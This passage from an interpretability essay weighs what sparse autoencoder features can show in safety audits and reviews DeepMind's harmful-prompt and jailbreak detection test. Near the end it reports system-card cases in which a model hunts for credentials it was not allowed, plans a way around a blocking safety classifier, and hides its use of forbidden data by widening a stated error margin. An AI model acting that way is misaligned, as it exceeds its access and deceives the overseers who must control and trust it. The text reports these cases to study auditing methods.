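This argument is strongest for behaviour that depends on rare features, such as a hidden response to one secret phrase, and weaker for behaviour that depends on rare combinations of common features. For example, a model may rarely lie about a test result, but text about lying and text about tests are both common, so a dictionary could well have features for each.

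How much the remainder matters also depends on what an auditor wants to claim. The auditor may want to make a positive claim, that a particular mechanism contributed to an output, or a claim of absence, that nothing else contributed or that the model has no mechanism of a certain kind.

Suppose a feature's input is 5, of which features A and B contribute 3 and 1 and an error node contributes 1. A's contribution is 3 whatever the error contains, but whether only A and B mattered depends on what is in the error. The error's contribution of 1 could be the sum of two missing mechanisms, one contributing 6 and the other −5. Each would then have a larger effect than A, even though together they add only 1.

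Positive claims can be wrong for other reasons, such as a misleading label or a step that the original model does not take. Researchers can investigate both problems without first explaining the rest of the activation, by checking the feature on new text and changing it in the original model.

An inactive dictionary feature is also evidence that a behaviour is absent, but the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the feature responds to the behaviour. Suppose 10% of an auditor's suspicious transcripts involve deliberate concealment, and a "concealment" feature is active in 70% of these and in 5% of the innocent ones. If the feature is inactive, the probability of concealment falls from 10% to about 3%. If the text is so unusual that the feature would be active in only 20% of real cases, the probability falls only to about 9%. For new kinds of behaviour, an auditor has no examples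 to estimate how often the feature would be active.

Narrower claims of absence are easier to support. Suppose that at the last layer, the features raise the score of "Austin" relative to "Dallas" by 4, while the error lowers it by 0.3. Whatever that error contains, it did not determine which of the two words scored higher. But errors in earlier layers may still have influenced the features that raised the score of "Austin". A designed model with a residual has the same limitation, since the residual could contain something the auditor is looking for.

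Researchers disagree about how much safety work depends on broad claims of absence. Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, thinks many people valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", which relies on exhaustive and highly accurate interpretations of a model. He agrees that SAEs have not met those hopes. But he doubts that exhaustive interpretability is much more valuable than the approximate kind, and argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful.

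Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unanticipated problems. He sees more value in correcting known problems when no data can isolate them. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies but also relies on gender. If gender and profession always go together in the training data, ordinary training cannot separate them. A researcher can instead look for features related to gender and remove them.

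Even this use involves a claim that information about gender is absent, when some might remain in the reconstruction error after the researcher removes the features. Testing for it would require biographies in which gender and profession are not correlated, which the researcher lacks. Marks also acknowledges that deleting gendered words works well on this task, so the original success is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first seemed. Another participant in the discussion doubted that developers would often lack suitable data in practice, since they could put the same effort into collecting better data.

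### Comparing lost fidelity with lost capability

The usual reason for accepting some remainder is that a readable model might be less capable or cost much more to train, so developers may not adopt it. Safety questions concern the models people use, most of which were not designed to be readable. A partial explanation of the model in use could therefore be more useful than a full explanation of a weaker one. Madsen and colleagues describe the same assumption behind the common practice of training the most capable model possible and then trying to reverse-engineer it.

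Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. A model with three simple rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the best and worst algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led researchers to correct errors in the data.

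These examples come from data with ready-made, meaningful variables, such as a person's age. Rudin's claim that simple and complex models often perform equally well is limited to such data. She acknowledges that deep learning has large advantages for images, although she thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. A language model receives a sequence of tokens and has to perform many different tasks, so her results do not show that a readable model could match it.

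Steerling-8B is a closer comparison. Madsen and colleagues report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similarly sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This suggests that interpretability might reduce performance only modestly. But laboratories also audit much more capable commercial models, and Steerling still has a residual and unexplained transformer layers. In practice, the choice is therefore between two partial explanations that leave out different things.

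The two losses have no common measure, even when both are expressed in training compute. Gao and colleagues reported that putting an SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4 damaged it as much as training it with about 10% of its compute would. If a designed model performed like an ordinary model trained with 30% of the compute, that would not show that the designed model loses less. The 10% describes only the version of GPT-4 with reconstructions, and users still have the original model at full strength. Users of the designed model would have to accept its lower performance, and the 30% would not measure how much of the model its explanation covers.

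A fairer comparison would choose a practical question, such as whether a model contains a planted flaw, and measure how often each approach yields the correct answer with the same total resources. It would also need to report separately how well each model performs, since people may reasonably disagree about how much capability to give up for a better explanation.

The choice is sometimes clear without a common measure. If two models predict equally well and one is readable, there is little reason to use the other and explain it afterwards. Rudin adds that users of an explanation model have two models to troubleshoot instead of one. But an auditor who has to assess an existing model cannot replace it with a more readable one, so the explanation model should be compared with other ways of examining the existing model.

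### Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made such a comparison when they tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They expected a detector that used only a few SAE features to rely on the relevant concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training data, which should help it work well on new kinds of prompt.

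They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, checked them on 1,014 similar ones, and then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from training. Some prompts only looked harmful. One might contain a dangerous request, for example, but ask the model only to repeat it in capital letters. The baseline was a linear probe on the whole activation.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The linear probe reached 1.0 on the training prompts and on similar ones, and about 0.999 on new ones. Detectors that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Detectors that used about 20 features fitted it and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations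 closed only about half of the gap.

These results combine the effect of the remainder with the effect of using only a few features. To separate them, Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the complete SAE reconstruction, without limiting the number of features. The table shows how much worse these probes did than probes on the original activations:

| SAE | Training prompts | Similar prompts | New prompts |
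|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss was negligible on familiar prompts but 16 to 27 times as large on new ones. This supports the concern that reconstructions lose more where they matter most for safety work. The loss on new prompts was still fairly small, so the reconstructions kept most of the information the probes needed. The remainder therefore explains only part of the SAEs' poor performance.

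Smith and colleagues consider several other explanations. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of concepts, the SAEs may have learned the right concepts imprecisely, or the SAEs' features may capture misleading patterns as easily as relevant ones. The team gave SAE research a lower priority because of these findings and negative results from other groups, though they still consider SAEs useful for some purposes.

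Smith and colleagues used SAEs to check their own data. A feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this before the main comparison. The correction also helped the linear probes, so the comparison slightly understates the value of SAEs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple baselines could match SAEs at detecting misleading patterns and identifying poor-quality datasets, but they do not rule out that SAEs may be useful for other tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, researchers from the same project suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. If so, reducing the remainder would not necessarily make SAEs more useful.

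Marks disputes that the DeepMind test measures how complete SAEs are. He argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce detectors that generalise better than linear probes. In the exchange he reposted, a DeepMind researcher replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but that a large gap suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection applies well to the detectors with few features, but less to the probes on complete reconstructions, which did worse even without a limit on the number of features.

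Another reader objected that the test uses a human definition of harmful intent, while the model may use a slightly different concept. An SAE could represent the model's concept correctly and still do badly on labels that people wrote. The reader proposed testing whether SAEs can predict the model's later behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, which would be closer to what an audit needs.

### How Anthropic used features in its 2026 audits

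Anthropic has used SAE features to investigate its own models before release. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in February 2026, Anthropic describes experimenting with SAE features and attribution graphs as practical tools in its alignment assessment. The later card for Claude Mythos Preview gives several detailed cases. There, Anthropic combines SAE features with an "activation verbalizer", which describes activations in ordinary language.

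In these cases, the researchers started with transcripts of unwanted behaviour and used the features to interpret them. In one, the model searched a running program's memory for passwords and other credentials it was not supposed to have. Features for security risks and a feature for persisting after failure were active. Anthropic concludes that the model represented its actions as potentially unsafe, but that neither method gave clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

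In another case, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission into a script. The model wrote that the block was appropriate, then planned a way around it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. But the activation verbalizer's output suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic's researchers interpret the features as evidence that the model was circumventing a check, but not that it thought doing so was wrong.

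The forum post *claude mythos preview system card* quotes a summary from the same card that makes a stronger claim, that such features indicate earlier versions of the model were aware that their actions were deceptive. For the permission case, the detailed analysis supports a weaker conclusion. It is unclear what an active "policy violation" feature implies about the model's view of its own actions. Reconstruction error is not the source of this uncertainty, since the features were active and the researchers had labels for them.

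Interventions also showed that a feature's label is not enough to predict its effect. Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in the transcript about credentials, and the model searched less because it refused more often. Weakening the feature also made the model search less, because it tried ordinary methods instead, without refusing. The researchers suggest that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it.

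They had less success explaining how later training had changed the model's behaviour. The effects of individual features often changed during training, so a change in behaviour did not correspond neatly to a feature becoming more or less active. Searching the training data for key phrases was sometimes more informative. They used probes and the activation verbalizer instead of SAE features to measure whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

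Most of these findings are positive claims, but one case includes a claim of absence. Researchers had told an earlier version of the model not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. The model then submitted this answer and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Because "no concerning features were active" when it wrote the search, Anthropic suggests the model found the answer by accident.

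This inference is stronger than one based only on inactive features, because features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active as soon as the answer appeared. The dictionary could therefore detect relevant concepts in very similar text. But according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, the SAE covered only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The same features would have stayed inactive if the model had represented an intention only in other layers, or only in the part of this layer's activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct.
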